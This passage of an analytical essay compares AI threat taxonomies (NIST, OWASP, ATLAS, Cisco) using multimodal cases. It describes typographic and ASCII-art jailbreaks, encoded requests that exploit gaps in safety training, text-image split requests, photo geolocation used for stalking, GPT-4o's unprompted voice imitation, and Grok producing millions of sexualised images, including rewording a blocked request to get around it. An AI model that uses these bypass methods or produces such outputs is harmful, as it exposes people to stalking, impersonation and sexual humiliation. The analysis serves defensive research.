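"Exploits an emergent capability" would make a bad category. Whether an ability is unplanned depends on what developers knew at the time, so the same attack would no longer fit the category once they learned of the ability. Analysts would also have to guess what a company had foreseen.

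### A vision model that could read

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from images and text together, and written labels could mislead it. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) called exploiting this weakness a typographic attack. When they wrote the word "iPod" eight times across a picture of a meerkat, CLIP classified the picture as an iPod with 95.5% confidence and gave "meerkat" 0.2%.

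The attack can also work without a written word. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes a poodle that CLIP classified as a piggy bank because of dollar signs in the picture. In *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI attributes the weakness to CLIP's degree of abstraction and says it believes earlier systems had not shown it. If CLIP couldn't connect the written word with the object, the word would not have led it to call the meerkat an iPod.

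NIST's evasion category fits this attack without change, because the attacker alters an input and the model assigns the wrong class. Vassilev and colleagues mention images in which an object that looks innocuous to people triggers the mistake, which fairly describes a handwritten note. In ATLAS, Craft Adversarial Data fits for the same reason.

But the label "evasion" doesn't record that the model could read. An engineer who saw only that label might have trained the model to resist faint pixel noise, which wouldn't teach it to ignore a written note stuck to an apple. Reading also mattered beyond misclassification, since later models could follow written instructions in images. This is easy to see in hindsight, but a record that mentioned reading would at least have given a tester something to follow up.

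### Forbidden words drawn in keyboard characters

The ASCII-art jailbreak in NIST's evasion chapter shows the same problem in a chatbot. Vassilev and colleagues argue that the drawn and typed prompts mean the same thing, so the model should treat them alike. Developers want a chatbot to understand words, but its ability to read a word drawn in slashes and hashes is a side effect that their safety training may not cover.

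NIST files this example under white-box evasion, which is odd because anyone can type a picture without knowing the model's parameters. An analyst could justify .022 (evasion) by NIST's example, .025 (black-box evasion) by what the attacker knew, or .018 (prompt injection) with goal .04 by what the attacker wanted. The last is the best choice because the attacker wants forbidden content.

The generative half of the taxonomy contains a better explanation, which NIST calls mismatched generalization. The attacker looks for inputs that the model can understand but that its safety training did not cover. If $C$ is the set of inputs a model understands and $S$ is the set its safety training covers, the attacker searches in

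$$C \setminus S,$$

the inputs that are in $C$ but not in $S$. Vassilev and colleagues give examples such as base64 encoding, simple ciphers and Pig Latin, and ASCII art belongs with them.

Mismatched generalization is the most useful idea in the NIST taxonomy for dealing with unplanned abilities. An ability that nobody planned enlarges $C$, while $S$ stays the same until someone notices. A developer can therefore look for new jailbreaks by listing the forms of input a new model understands and checking whether it refuses forbidden requests in each one. But mismatched generalization has no NISTAML number of its own, so it can't be a category in a database organised by those numbers. It also explains only failures of safety training, which excludes attacks on CLIP, because CLIP had no refusals to get around, and may exclude a chatbot working out where a photograph was taken, because the chatbot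 may have no rule against it.

### Finding a person from an ordinary photograph

Traditional systems for locating photographs compared them with a large collection of reference images or learned to assign them to regions on a map. *GeoShield* (2025) points out that general vision-language models are good at this task without explicit training for it. They can use what they have learned about buildings, plants, road markings and shop signs.

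In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on four sets of photographs. The models did poorly on generic street views but reached 61% accuracy on pictures resembling social media posts. This difference is worrying for privacy because people share pictures of their lives on social media.

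*GeoShield* cites another study in which OpenAI's o3 identified the right street in 60% of cases. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes work in which o3 was much better than non-experts at locating privacy-sensitive photographs, and the researchers simulated an attacker who improves the guess by adding contextual clues. The 60% and 61% figures measure different things on different pictures, so they don't confirm each other, and both come from models that are now more than a year old.

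A photograph with few clues about where it was taken offers less protection than it used to. *GEO-Detective* (2025) presents an agent that located difficult pictures more accurately and cut the share of "unknown" answers by more than half.

Standard benchmarks have also made general models look less dangerous relative to specialised ones. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that between 56% and 98% of benchmark test images came from photographers whose other pictures were in the reference data, so a system could score well by recognising a photographer's habits. When they removed this overlap from one benchmark, three methods lost 27% to 39% of their country-level accuracy relative to a control. Two general vision-language models with no geolocation training took the top two places, and the previous leaders, both specialised systems, fell to third and fourth.

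These rankings show that a model with an unplanned ability can outperform systems built for the same task, so a company can't assess the risk by checking only its specialised products. The rankings don't measure how often a model can find someone's home.

### Privacy categories that assume a stored secret

Suppose a woman posts a picture of the view from her balcony, and a stalker uploads it to a chatbot and asks for the address. How a taxonomy classifies this attack depends on where the chatbot got its answer.

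| How the chatbot can give the address | NIST | OWASP 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It memorised the address from its training data | .038 Data Extraction | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| It finds the address in the application's database | .038 Data Extraction | LLM02 |
| It infers the address from the view, after the stalker gets past a refusal | .018 Prompt Injection, with goal .04 Misuse | LLM01 Prompt Injection |
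| It infers the address from the view and never refuses | None | LLM02, at a stretch |

NIST's privacy goal for generative AI covers restricted information that is part of the system or that the system can access, including training data, system prompts and connected databases. The woman's address was in none of these. The model worked it out from a photograph the stalker supplied.

Attribute inference and property inference, two terms from the predictive half of NIST's taxonomy, fit the balcony picture less well than they seem to, because both describe attacks that reveal information about training data. In attribute inference, an attacker works out sensitive details about records in that data, and in property inference, the attacker learns something about the data as a whole. The balcony picture doesn't have to be in the training data, so an analyst who chose either term would send an engineer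 to look for a leak that doesn't exist.

An attack meets NIST's misuse goal only if it gets around a restriction, and developers can't write a specific restriction for an ability they don't know about. The taxonomy may therefore exclude the first attack that exploits an unplanned ability but include the same attack later, once the developer has added a restriction against it. A general rule against helping stalkers would narrow this gap, but only if the model recognised a plain question about a view as stalking.

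OWASP's disclosure entry, *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*, is a little more flexible. It counts personally identifiable information as sensitive, which clearly includes a home address. Infosecurity Magazine describes the 2026 entry as covering confidential or regulated data that a system exposes through an unauthorised channel, typically after users have entered it by accident. But the stalker used the ordinary chat window, and the system never held the address. An engineer who followed the label and tightened database permissions would not prevent this attack. A more relevant fix would be to have the model name only the country or region when a picture appears to show a private home, although this would hinder journalists who use location to verify photographs.

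ATLAS has a plausible label in External Harms. MITRE's *External Harms* describes an adversary who abuses access to a victim system and uses its "resources or capabilities" to cause harm elsewhere. "Capabilities" is broad enough to cover an ability that nobody planned, but "victim system" fits less well because the stalker may be a paying customer using the chatbot normally.

Classifying the harm by who suffers it is similarly difficult. The parent entry describes User Harm as harm to the system's users, and the woman may never have used the chatbot. MITRE's entry for *User Harm* refers to individual victims of the attack, which fits her better. Its *Societal Harm* entry concerns the general public or vulnerable groups, so User Harm is the sensible choice. That category covers the damage but not how the stalker found her. Reconnaissance doesn't cover this either, because MITRE defines that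 tactic as gathering information about the AI system, not about a person.

The woman's best defence is the one *GeoShield* proposes, which is to alter her photographs with adversarial perturbations so that models can't locate them. Her picture would then be an adversarial example, and a strict reader of NIST's definitions could call it an integrity violation because it stops the model from doing what its user asked. The taxonomy would have a label for her self-defence but none for the stalker's question. NIST plainly doesn't intend this result, but it follows from defining every attacker's goal by what happens to the AI system.

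### What goals absorb and techniques miss

A taxonomy organised by attackers' goals can immediately classify an attack that exploits a new ability if the goal is already listed. NIST could classify typographic and ASCII art attacks without adding a category because attackers had sought wrong labels and forbidden answers before. Companies also don't have to relabel old records, so yearly counts remain comparable.

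The disadvantage of classifying attacks by goal is that it hides important changes in method. A company that logged every jailbreak under misuse wouldn't notice from its totals that users had moved from role-play to ASCII art. This classification also fails when the new ability harms someone outside the system, as the balcony picture shows.

Lists of goals change, but slowly. MITRE has added four tactics to ATLAS since October 2023: Privilege Escalation, Credential Access, Command and Control, and Lateral Movement. All four have counterparts in ATT&CK, so these goals were already familiar from ordinary hacking and were not created by new AI abilities.

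A scheme organised by techniques can be more precise, but only after someone writes an entry for the technique. Once MITRE gives a technique a number, analysts can count cases, attach examples and look up defences. Until then, they have to file cases under the nearest existing entry, and a later search for the new number will miss those cases unless someone relabels them.

The wait doesn't have to be long, because the location studies from 2025 would already meet the standard for MITRE's Feasible label. Cunningham and Dotter also list a rapid-response capability among the recent additions to ATLAS. Scope is the harder obstacle, because MITRE would have to decide whether an ordinary question to a working chatbot counts as an attack technique.

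Adding an entry for every ability also has a drawback. If Base64, Pig Latin, ASCII art and every other code a model understands each had a number, engineers would see many small problems where there is mainly one, which is that safety training covers less than the model understands. A single numbered entry for mismatched generalization, with each trick recorded beneath it, would show the common cause without hiding the new ability. It wouldn't help with the balcony picture, where the developer has set no rule for the model to break.

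### When "unclassified" is the right label

A residual category, such as "unclassified", would let analysts record an attack that fits no existing entry. This would keep unfamiliar cases visible, though it wouldn't improve the taxonomy's coverage. If analysts have to pick the nearest label, they might scatter ten cases of location inference across disclosure, prompt injection and user harm, and nobody would see that the cases belong together.

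Busy analysts may use the category to avoid difficult decisions. To limit this, analysts should have to write down what the model did and why the closest existing label is wrong, and the publisher should review the cases at every release. When several cases share a mechanism, the publisher can create an entry for it and move them there, keeping a record of their original label so that the trend can still be tracked.

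A taxonomy should also separate "unclassified" from "out of scope", because they call for different responses. An unfamiliar jailbreak is within NIST's scope and may need a new number, but the unrestricted question about the balcony is outside that scope, so adding numbers would not cover it. A security team should still record that case and pass it to whoever handles privacy or product policy, since the woman is in the same danger whether or not the stalker had to get past a refusal.

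## Where do harmful outputs go when nobody attacked the model?

When a model causes harm and nobody attacked it, the NIST taxonomy and ATLAS often have no good label for what happened, and OWASP has one mainly for false output. Schemes that sort by harm do have labels, but an engineer learns less from them about what to fix. The harms that often lack a good security label include accidents, such as GPT-4o's imitation of a user's voice, and misuse of a working feature, such as the sexualised photographs that people made with Grok.

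### An answer in the user's own voice

GPT-4o can listen to a user and answer aloud in a preset voice. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the model occasionally imitated the user's voice during testing without anyone asking it to. In a clip that OpenAI released and Futurism described, the model shouts "No!" for no obvious reason and then continues in a voice like the user's.

ChatGPT's voice mode depends on the model's ability to generate voices, so OpenAI couldn't remove it. It trained the model on examples in the preset voices, which it had created with voice actors. It also built a separate classifier that checks the audio as the model speaks and blocks the output if the voice doesn't match the preset. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. About 4% of its alarms were false in English and about 5% in other languages. OpenAI acknowledges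 that the model itself still has the weakness.

A company that moderates a voice assistant by reading transcripts would miss this failure, because the words could be ordinary. OpenAI normally scored only the text of GPT-4o's spoken answers, and had to make an exception to test for voice imitation.

The NIST taxonomy leaves this case out because there was no adversary. It would cover a fraudster who bypassed the preset-voice restriction to imitate a company director. The same classifier might have stopped both imitations, but an engineer guided by the taxonomy would consider it only after the fraud.

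ATLAS has no label for the accident either, because MITRE defines every tactic by what "the adversary" is trying to do, and the user was only having a conversation.

The imitation seems to fit OWASP's broad definition of prompt injection, which includes input from legitimate users, as Infosecurity Magazine points out. The user's speech did change the model's behaviour in a way OpenAI had not intended. But an engineer who relied on that label would look for a hostile instruction or restrict the assistant's permissions, and neither would stop the imitation.

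### What people did with Grok

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress the people in real photographs, or to put them in bikinis or sexual poses, and the account posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then through 8 January, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine.

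There are two main estimates of how many were sexualised:

| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, posted 1–7 January | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share | At least 41% | About 65% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | Just over 3 million |

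The estimates are compatible, since the CCDH counted more kinds of people over a slightly longer period. Both relied on AI models to classify the pictures. The CCDH's figure of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it is based on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The images also only appeared to show children, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the CCDH's table, which labels them "likely" children.

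Neither estimate measures consent. The CCDH counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, so Musk's picture of himself would qualify. But many of the people depicted clearly had not agreed. Conger and colleagues quote a woman who demanded that an image be deleted because she had never given permission, and they found the targets included ordinary users of X as well as celebrities.

Grok users often had no safeguard to defeat. An AFP report published by SpaceDaily gives "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes" as examples of prompts that worked. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), a study of more than 20,000 images and 50,000 requests, attributes the images to a lack of guardrails. xAI had also made sexual content part of the product by adding a "Spicy Mode" to Grok the previous August, according to TechSpot.

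X at first held users responsible. Its safety team's statement of 3 January warned people who prompted Grok to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM) of suspensions and legal consequences, but did not apologise for how Grok worked, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a more apologetic post about "lapses in safeguards", but that post came from the Grok chatbot's account, so it is poor evidence of what xAI had found or intended.

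The product then changed in two steps. Conger and colleagues report that X restricted image creation through Grok to paying users on 8 January, though Nolan (2026) dates Grok's announcement to the 9th. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the company said on 14 January that it had blocked all users from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. DW adds that X also blocked the generation of such images in places where they are illegal.

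These limits were incomplete. A week later, the Grok account mostly ignored requests for images of women in bikinis but still produced them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and people could still make sexual images privately in Grok's app and on its website. By then, several governments had opened investigations.

### Misuse with no restriction to break

Most of these requests fall outside NIST's misuse category, which requires someone to deliberately circumvent a technical restriction. Vassilev and colleagues give system prompts and safety training as examples. X said it had zero tolerance for non-consensual nudity, but a policy that the software doesn't enforce is not a technical restriction. Paying for a subscription to keep using the image editor doesn't circumvent anything either.

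After 14 January the answer is less clear. Suppose a man asks for a bikini picture of a colleague, gets no response, and asks for a leotard instead. He has deliberately got around the block, so an analyst could reasonably record a misuse violation. If he had asked for the leotard first, he would not have circumvented anything, even though the picture of his colleague would be the same.

This also makes trends hard to interpret. A company that logged only NIST's misuse violations might have recorded almost none in the first week of January, when Grok was posting hundreds of thousands of images a day. It might then have recorded many more after introducing a block. Someone who saw only the log would think the block had made matters worse.

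ATLAS has a better label, External Harms, since the users did use Grok's capabilities to harm people outside the system. The closest sub-technique is again User Harm, which MITRE applies to individual victims. Reputational Harm concerns public trust in organisations, although its entry mentions false impersonations. An analyst who chose it would be recording damage to the reputation of xAI or X rather than the woman's.

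Taken literally, the entry's phrase "victim system" makes Grok a victim. The phrase fits even worse here than it did for the stalker's chatbot, because xAI, which owns Grok, was promoting the feature.

### OWASP's exception for false content

OWASP includes some failures that need no attacker. Its *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* entry covers false or misleading output that appears credible, and lists hallucination, in which a model makes up plausible content, as a major cause. One of the entry's two scenarios involves attackers who publish malicious software under package names that coding assistants tend to invent. In the other, which OWASP explicitly says needs no active attacker, a company offers a medical chatbot that isn't accurate enough, patients are harmed, and the company loses a lawsuit. NIST would leave this case out of its taxonomy.

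The 2026 edition moved Misinformation from ninth place to seventh and broadened its definition. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary, the output now only has to be credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. A model's misreading of a scanned invoice therefore counts if a payment system acts on it, even if no person believed the figure.

Incident data moved Misinformation up OWASP's list. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Invicti reports that Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the practitioner vote but near the top in the incident data, the widest gap for any entry. The voters were presumably thinking about attackers more than the records justified.

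Misinformation fits the voice case only in some circumstances. If someone recorded the call and a listener later thought the user had spoken the model's words, the imitation would be misleading in the way OWASP describes. But a user who hears it live knows that the model is speaking, and may be alarmed for that reason.

OWASP's misinformation category fits Grok's pictures even less well. The pictures are false in that the woman shown never posed that way, but they can humiliate her even when every viewer knows that Grok made them. Many viewers did know, because Grok posted the images from its own account. OWASP recommends grounding answers in reliable sources, checking them against other evidence and labelling AI-generated content. A label might protect her from people who would otherwise believe the picture, but the picture would stay online.

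### What harm-based schemes record

NIST covers both cases in a different document, its generative AI profile (AI 600-1), published in July 2024. The profile lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Information security is one of them, and most of the 12 don't require an attack on a model. The risk of obscene, degrading or abusive content includes non-consensual intimate images and synthetic child sexual abuse material. The Grok case belongs there, though an analyst might hesitate to count every bikini picture as an intimate image. The data privacy risk includes the unauthorised use of biometric information, which can include a person's voice.

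An engineer could therefore look up the Grok case in NIST's taxonomy, find nothing, and wrongly conclude that NIST does not address it. OWASP's crosswalk to AI 600-1 may not help, because it starts from OWASP's ten risks and so has no row for any other risk.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, built a more detailed scheme from 499 publicly reported incidents. For each incident, they recorded the kind of output, who suffered, up to two harms, and every failure that contributed. The scheme lists 41 harms and 14 failure modes, meaning ways a system, its makers or its users cause harm.

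The table gives the closest match for each case in all five schemes.

| Scheme | GPT-4o imitates a user | Users sexualise photographs with Grok |
|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | Out of scope | Out of scope, unless the user circumvents a restriction |
| OWASP 2026 | Prompt Injection, read literally | No good match |
| ATLAS | None | External Harms: User Harm |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Data privacy | Obscene, degrading or abusive content |
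| Li and colleagues | Audio; end user; impersonation; failure to comply with contextual norms | Image; individuals beyond the end user; sexualisation; malicious use |

Recording the output's modality and the victim separately revealed a pattern that the security schemes would hide. Hallucination was common in systems that produced text, but malicious use was the most frequent failure in those that produced images, audio, video or a mixture. OWASP's exception for false content therefore fits a typical chatbot failure much better than the usual failure of image, voice and video generators. Most of the incidents also harmed people who had not been using the system.

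These figures describe reported incidents rather than everything that happens. Li and colleagues warn that sensational cases such as deepfakes may be over-represented, while companies have little reason to publicise problems they find in their own testing. GPT-4o's imitation was one such problem, and it is public only because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

The scheme also gives little guidance on repairs. Its category "failure to comply with contextual norms" includes parroting, which describes the voice imitation well, but it also includes gibberish, so the label doesn't suggest a fix such as a classifier that compares voices. Where a report left the actual harm unclear, the researchers coded the worst case they could imagine, so analysts could code the voice imitation differently if one imagined a fright and another bank fraud.

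The Grok case shows a more serious gap in the list. "Malicious use" describes what many users did, but it attributes the failure to them, much as X's first statement did. The list has a failure mode for safeguards that don't work, but none that clearly covers a company's decision to release an image editor without adequate safeguards. "Unanticipated use" is the closest, but a company already selling a Spicy Mode had reason to anticipate this use. A harm-based scheme can therefore describe the victim accurately and still omit the party best placed to prevent the harm.

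Automation can also introduce errors. The OECD incident monitor's entry *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) rightly records harm to people's rights and dignity. But its AI-generated summary describes all of the roughly 3 million images as non-consensual, which the CCDH's method could not establish.

### Should security schemes include safety failures?

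One view is that security threat taxonomies should cover only adversaries. The best reason is that accidents and attacks need different evidence. OpenAI's finding that its classifier caught every meaningful deviation is reassuring about accidents, because nobody is trying to get past the classifier when a model imitates a voice by accident. It is much less reassuring about a fraudster, who can keep trying until an imitation gets through. If a company recorded both under one label, it might treat a good result on accidents as proof that it had also solved the problem of attacks.

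Supporters of a narrow scope also worry about who is held responsible. A security team can fix a bypassed filter, but it usually can't decide whether the company should offer an image editor that undresses people. If the security team takes on the case, executives may consider it dealt with. Calling the users attackers also makes xAI look like a target, though it built the feature and could restrict it.

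The other view is that companies will use these schemes as complete checklists whatever the scope statement says, so anything left out will go untested. Grok is a good example. A tester who looks only for ways to break safeguards could find nothing to report in a model that has none, but typing "put her in a bikini" would have quickly revealed the problem.

Incident counts support this worry. Among the 499 cases, Li and colleagues recorded malicious use 198 times and a lack of robustness against adversarial prompting only 19 times. Press coverage probably exaggerates the ratio, but a company whose checklist covered only adversarial prompting would be preparing for a small part of the reported incidents.

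The argument for a narrow scope is convincing for GPT-4o's imitation, which OpenAI could treat as a product defect by measuring how often it happens, fixing it and testing again. The argument is weaker for Grok, because many of its users behaved like adversaries in the sense that matters for testing. They wanted to harm or humiliate someone, and a user whose request for a bikini is refused may ask for a leotard instead. They were acting against the woman in the photograph, and NIST's definition misses this because it covers only actions against the system's restrictions.

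Including such cases wouldn't have to shift the blame to users. A record could name the woman as the target, the user as the person who misused the feature, and xAI as the company able to limit it. Naming xAI matters because, according to Conger and colleagues, X significantly reduced the number of images by restricting the feature to paying users, even before it blocked the edits themselves.

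## Do newer or differently built taxonomies fit better?

Newer taxonomies cover more multimodal cases than NIST, OWASP or ATLAS do, but most still don't show how an input caused the failure. Cisco's framework comes closest because it has categories for images, sound and combined inputs, although these overlap with its ordinary categories. Recording the modality in a separate field would work better and would let analysts keep the labels they already use.

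### Cisco's multimodal categories

Amy Chang, who leads AI security research at Cisco, says in Axios' *Cisco lays out new framework for securing AI* (2025) that her team built a new scheme because it found existing ones insufficient. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques.

The scheme covers modality in two main places. Under the objective Goal Hijacking, technique AITech-1.4 has four subtechniques: Image-Text Injection, Image Manipulation, Audio Command Injection and Video Overlay Manipulation. A separate objective, OB-019, covers cross-modal risks. One of its techniques, Fusion Payload Split, fits well the case of a user who uploads a photograph of a bomb and types "How do I make this?" NIST, OWASP and ATLAS have no equivalent.

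Cisco's framework also has 25 categories of harmful content, which apply whether or not anyone attacked the model. The sexualised pictures that people made with Grok fit one of them. The case of a stalker who asks a chatbot to work out where a woman's balcony is from a photograph she took there fits the privacy category, which Chang and colleagues describe as covering information that a model infers. GPT-4o's imitation of a user's voice still has no good match, because the framework's impersonation entries describe attackers who assume a false identity.

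The multimodal entries overlap with the ordinary ones. A command that a stranger hides in a screenshot is both an indirect prompt injection (AITech-1.2) and a multimodal injection (AITech-1.4). The bomb request is both a jailbreak (AITech-2.1) and a Fusion Payload Split (AITech-19.2). Chang and colleagues acknowledge that one technique can serve several objectives, but an analyst who must record a single number still has to choose between the entries.

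Some of Cisco's names are also misleading. A seller's doctored photograph of a fake watch would go under Image Manipulation, and therefore under Goal Hijacking, although the shopping assistant has only misperceived the watch and its goal hasn't changed. Cisco has an objective called Adversarial Evasion, but it covers attacks that adapt to their environment or to a particular model. NIST uses "evasion" for adversarial examples, so matching the two schemes by name would be wrong.

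The report's numbering is also inconsistent. AITech-1.3 is multi-agent prompt injection in the body but goal manipulation in the appendix, and OB-002 is data theft in one place and jailbreak in the other. Other organisations rely on these numbers. Cisco says that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, maps the framework's techniques to its own requirements. The web version, Cisco's *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework*, adds descriptions and examples, and the company promises regular updates, so anyone who cites a number should also give the name and date.

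Chang and colleagues compare Cisco's framework with others on seven dimensions and give it a "Yes" on every one. They give OWASP's taxonomy a "No" for multimodality, although its 2025 edition had already described an attack through an image. Kiribuchi and colleagues, who reviewed that edition, listed multimodal interactions among its concerns. The comparison is useful for seeing what Cisco wanted to add, but it isn't an independent test.

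### A taxonomy for pricing risk

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) groups 53 threats into nine domains: misuse, poisoning, privacy, adversarial attacks, biases, unreliable outputs, drift (declining accuracy as the world changes), supply chain and intellectual property. Huwyler links each domain to kinds of loss, such as legal costs or damage to reputation, so that a company can simulate its possible losses from AI failures and decide how much money to set aside.

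The taxonomy has no field for modality, which is reasonable for estimating a loss, since a payment sent to a fraudster costs the same whether the command was typed or spoken. But Huwyler also wants companies to work out whether a defence is worth its price, and a text filter is worth much less to a company whose attackers use sound.

To validate the taxonomy, Huwyler classified 133 incidents that the public AI Incident Database recorded between 30 May and 17 November 2025. Every incident fitted, with 81 under misuse, 36 under unreliable outputs, 7 under supply chain and 9 across the other six domains.

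Full coverage is weaker evidence than it sounds, because very broad categories can cover anything. If the incidents were a random sample and Huwyler classified them correctly, the result would suggest that few similar incidents lack a category. The upper 95% limit on the share that don't fit would be

$$1 - 0.05^{1/133} \approx 2.2\%.$$

But Huwyler had also drawn on the AI Incident Database when prioritising threats within each domain, so the test wasn't fully independent.

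The result also doesn't show whether the taxonomy separates different kinds of failure or whether two coders would classify incidents the same way. The misuse domain includes prompt injection, jailbreaks and deepfakes, so a command in a screenshot and a sexualised picture from Grok would both count as misuse. Huwyler reports no second coder. Two people who assigned domains at random in the proportions Huwyler found would agree about 45% of the time, so even 80% raw agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.64. Because Huwyler doesn't break the incidents down by modality, the 100% figure can't show how well the taxonomy handles images or sound.

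### Sorting by what the attack compromises

The survey of attacks on multimodal models by Jain and colleagues, published in March 2026, groups attacks into four families by the attacker's main objective. Of the 65 works it covers, 20 deal with attacks on the model's integrity (whether it perceives and answers correctly), 21 with attacks on its safety rules, 14 with attacks on control over what it does, and 11 with attacks on its training. One work is counted twice.

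One method in the survey illustrates the survey's objection to sorting by modality. It optimises an image or a recording until the model treats it like a forbidden written instruction. A taxonomy sorted by modality would list this method twice, and a reader who looked only under images might not learn that it also works with sound.

This is a good argument against making modality the main category, but not against recording it. Jain and colleagues record it themselves, which lets them report that only four of the 65 works specifically target video. They also use it within the safety family to distinguish single-modality jailbreaks from "multimodal composite" ones, such as the bomb request. The parts of a composite jailbreak may look harmless on their own.

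The families still overlap. Jain and colleagues use an inaudible command in a recording as an example of an integrity attack, but they put malicious prompts blended into images or audio in the control family. They also exclude failures without an adversary, so their taxonomy doesn't cover GPT-4o's voice imitation.

The table applies the three newer schemes to the seven cross-modal cases used earlier to compare NIST, OWASP and ATLAS. Cisco has two columns because an analyst can often choose between a multimodal entry and an ordinary one. Of the possible pairs of cases, 19 need different defences, and the last row shows how many of those 19 get different labels.

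| Case | Chang and colleagues, multimodal entry | Chang and colleagues, ordinary entry where possible | Huwyler | Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's command written in a picture | Image-Text Injection | Indirect Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection | Prompt injection |
| User's forbidden request written in a picture | Image-Text Injection | Jailbreak | LLM Jailbreaking | Composite jailbreak |
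| Altered picture that causes a false description | Image Manipulation | Image Manipulation | Adversarial Patch/Image | Signal perturbation |
| Altered picture that gets past a moderator | Image Manipulation | Image Manipulation | Adversarial Patch/Image | Signal perturbation |
| Request divided between text and picture | Fusion Payload Split | Jailbreak | LLM Jailbreaking | Composite jailbreak |
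| Stranger's command in sound | Audio Command Injection | Indirect Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection | Prompt injection |
| User's disguised spoken request | Audio Command Injection | Jailbreak | LLM Jailbreaking | Single-modality jailbreak |
| **Pairs separated, out of 19** | 18 | 15 | 15 | 17 |

NIST and ATLAS also separate 15. Cisco's framework therefore does better only if analysts consistently choose the multimodal entries. If two companies choose differently, their records won't be comparable even though they use the same taxonomy.

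### What comparisons of schemes have tested

Seven hand-picked cases can't settle which scheme is best. Researchers have made larger comparisons, but they didn't design them around modality.

Kiribuchi and colleagues tried to match eleven types of attack to entries in NIST and ATLAS. They found no entry in ATLAS for attribute inference, property inference, prompt stealing, adversarial fine-tuning or Rowhammer, which flips bits in a computer's memory. They found no entry in NIST for code injection or adversarial fine-tuning. MITRE has since added dozens of techniques to ATLAS, which may have closed some of its gaps.

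Kiribuchi and colleagues treat prompt injection as one type of attack, which they map to six NIST numbers and four ATLAS techniques. Typed and spoken commands share a row, so the comparison could not have revealed a gap between them. They sort the research papers they cite by modality, but in a separate table.

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several AI agents work together. They used generative AI to propose about 1,700 candidate threats, had a certified specialist review them, and organised the results into nine categories. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative had the highest coverage, at 65.3%.

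The 65.3% figure is easy to misread, because Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework covered a majority of any category. The two results are compatible if 65.3% is the average score divided by the maximum score of 3. The average would then be about 1.96, and a framework that ignored every threat would still get 33%.

None of the nine categories concerns modality. The researchers also instructed the AI to propose only threats that differ from those already documented for single models, which rules out most known attacks through pictures and sound. A framework could therefore score well on this test without mentioning pictures or sound.

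In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested three methods of threat modelling, the practice of looking for security problems in a system's design. They applied each method to one company's system, which reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports. They then compared each method's list of threats with OWASP's 2025 list.

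Nine of OWASP's ten categories were relevant. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI each covered four of these, and the third method covered three. None found threats involving the supply chain, improper output handling, excessive agency, leaked system prompts or misinformation. Seven members of the company's development team rated ThreatFinderAI highest, but they had only read a report about the methods, not used them. The researchers acknowledge that one system and seven people are too few to generalise from.

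The PDF attachments could have made this a multimodal test, because a PDF can contain a command in its text or in a scanned page. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI both flagged the PDF step for prompt injection, but OWASP puts both kinds of command in that category. A method that accounted for only the text would therefore get the same credit as one that also accounted for the scan.

These comparisons can find a gap in a taxonomy only if the missing item is on the list they compare it against. A test of multimodal fit would need to include pairs of cases that differ only in how the input arrived, such as the same command printed in a picture and spoken in a recording. At least two analysts would then have to label the cases independently.

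### Five fields for one event

An alternative is to describe each incident with several labels instead of one. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) takes a step in this direction by treating harm taxonomies and ATLAS as complementary ways to structure incident reports. In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) go further by giving each attack on an AI agent one main class, based on how it works, and separately recording the delivery channel, the attacker's objective, the impact and other properties.

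A scheme for multimodal models could use five fields: entry modality, delivery route, mechanism, property violated and harm. The table shows possible values and applies them to three cases that are hard to classify under existing schemes.

| Field | Possible values | Bomb photograph with "How do I make this?" | Doctored photograph of a fake watch | Balcony photograph used by a stalker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
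| Entry modality | Text, image, audio, video, or any combination | Text and image | Image | Text and image |
| Delivery route | Main user, outside content, physical surroundings, training or stored data | Main user | Outside content | Main user |
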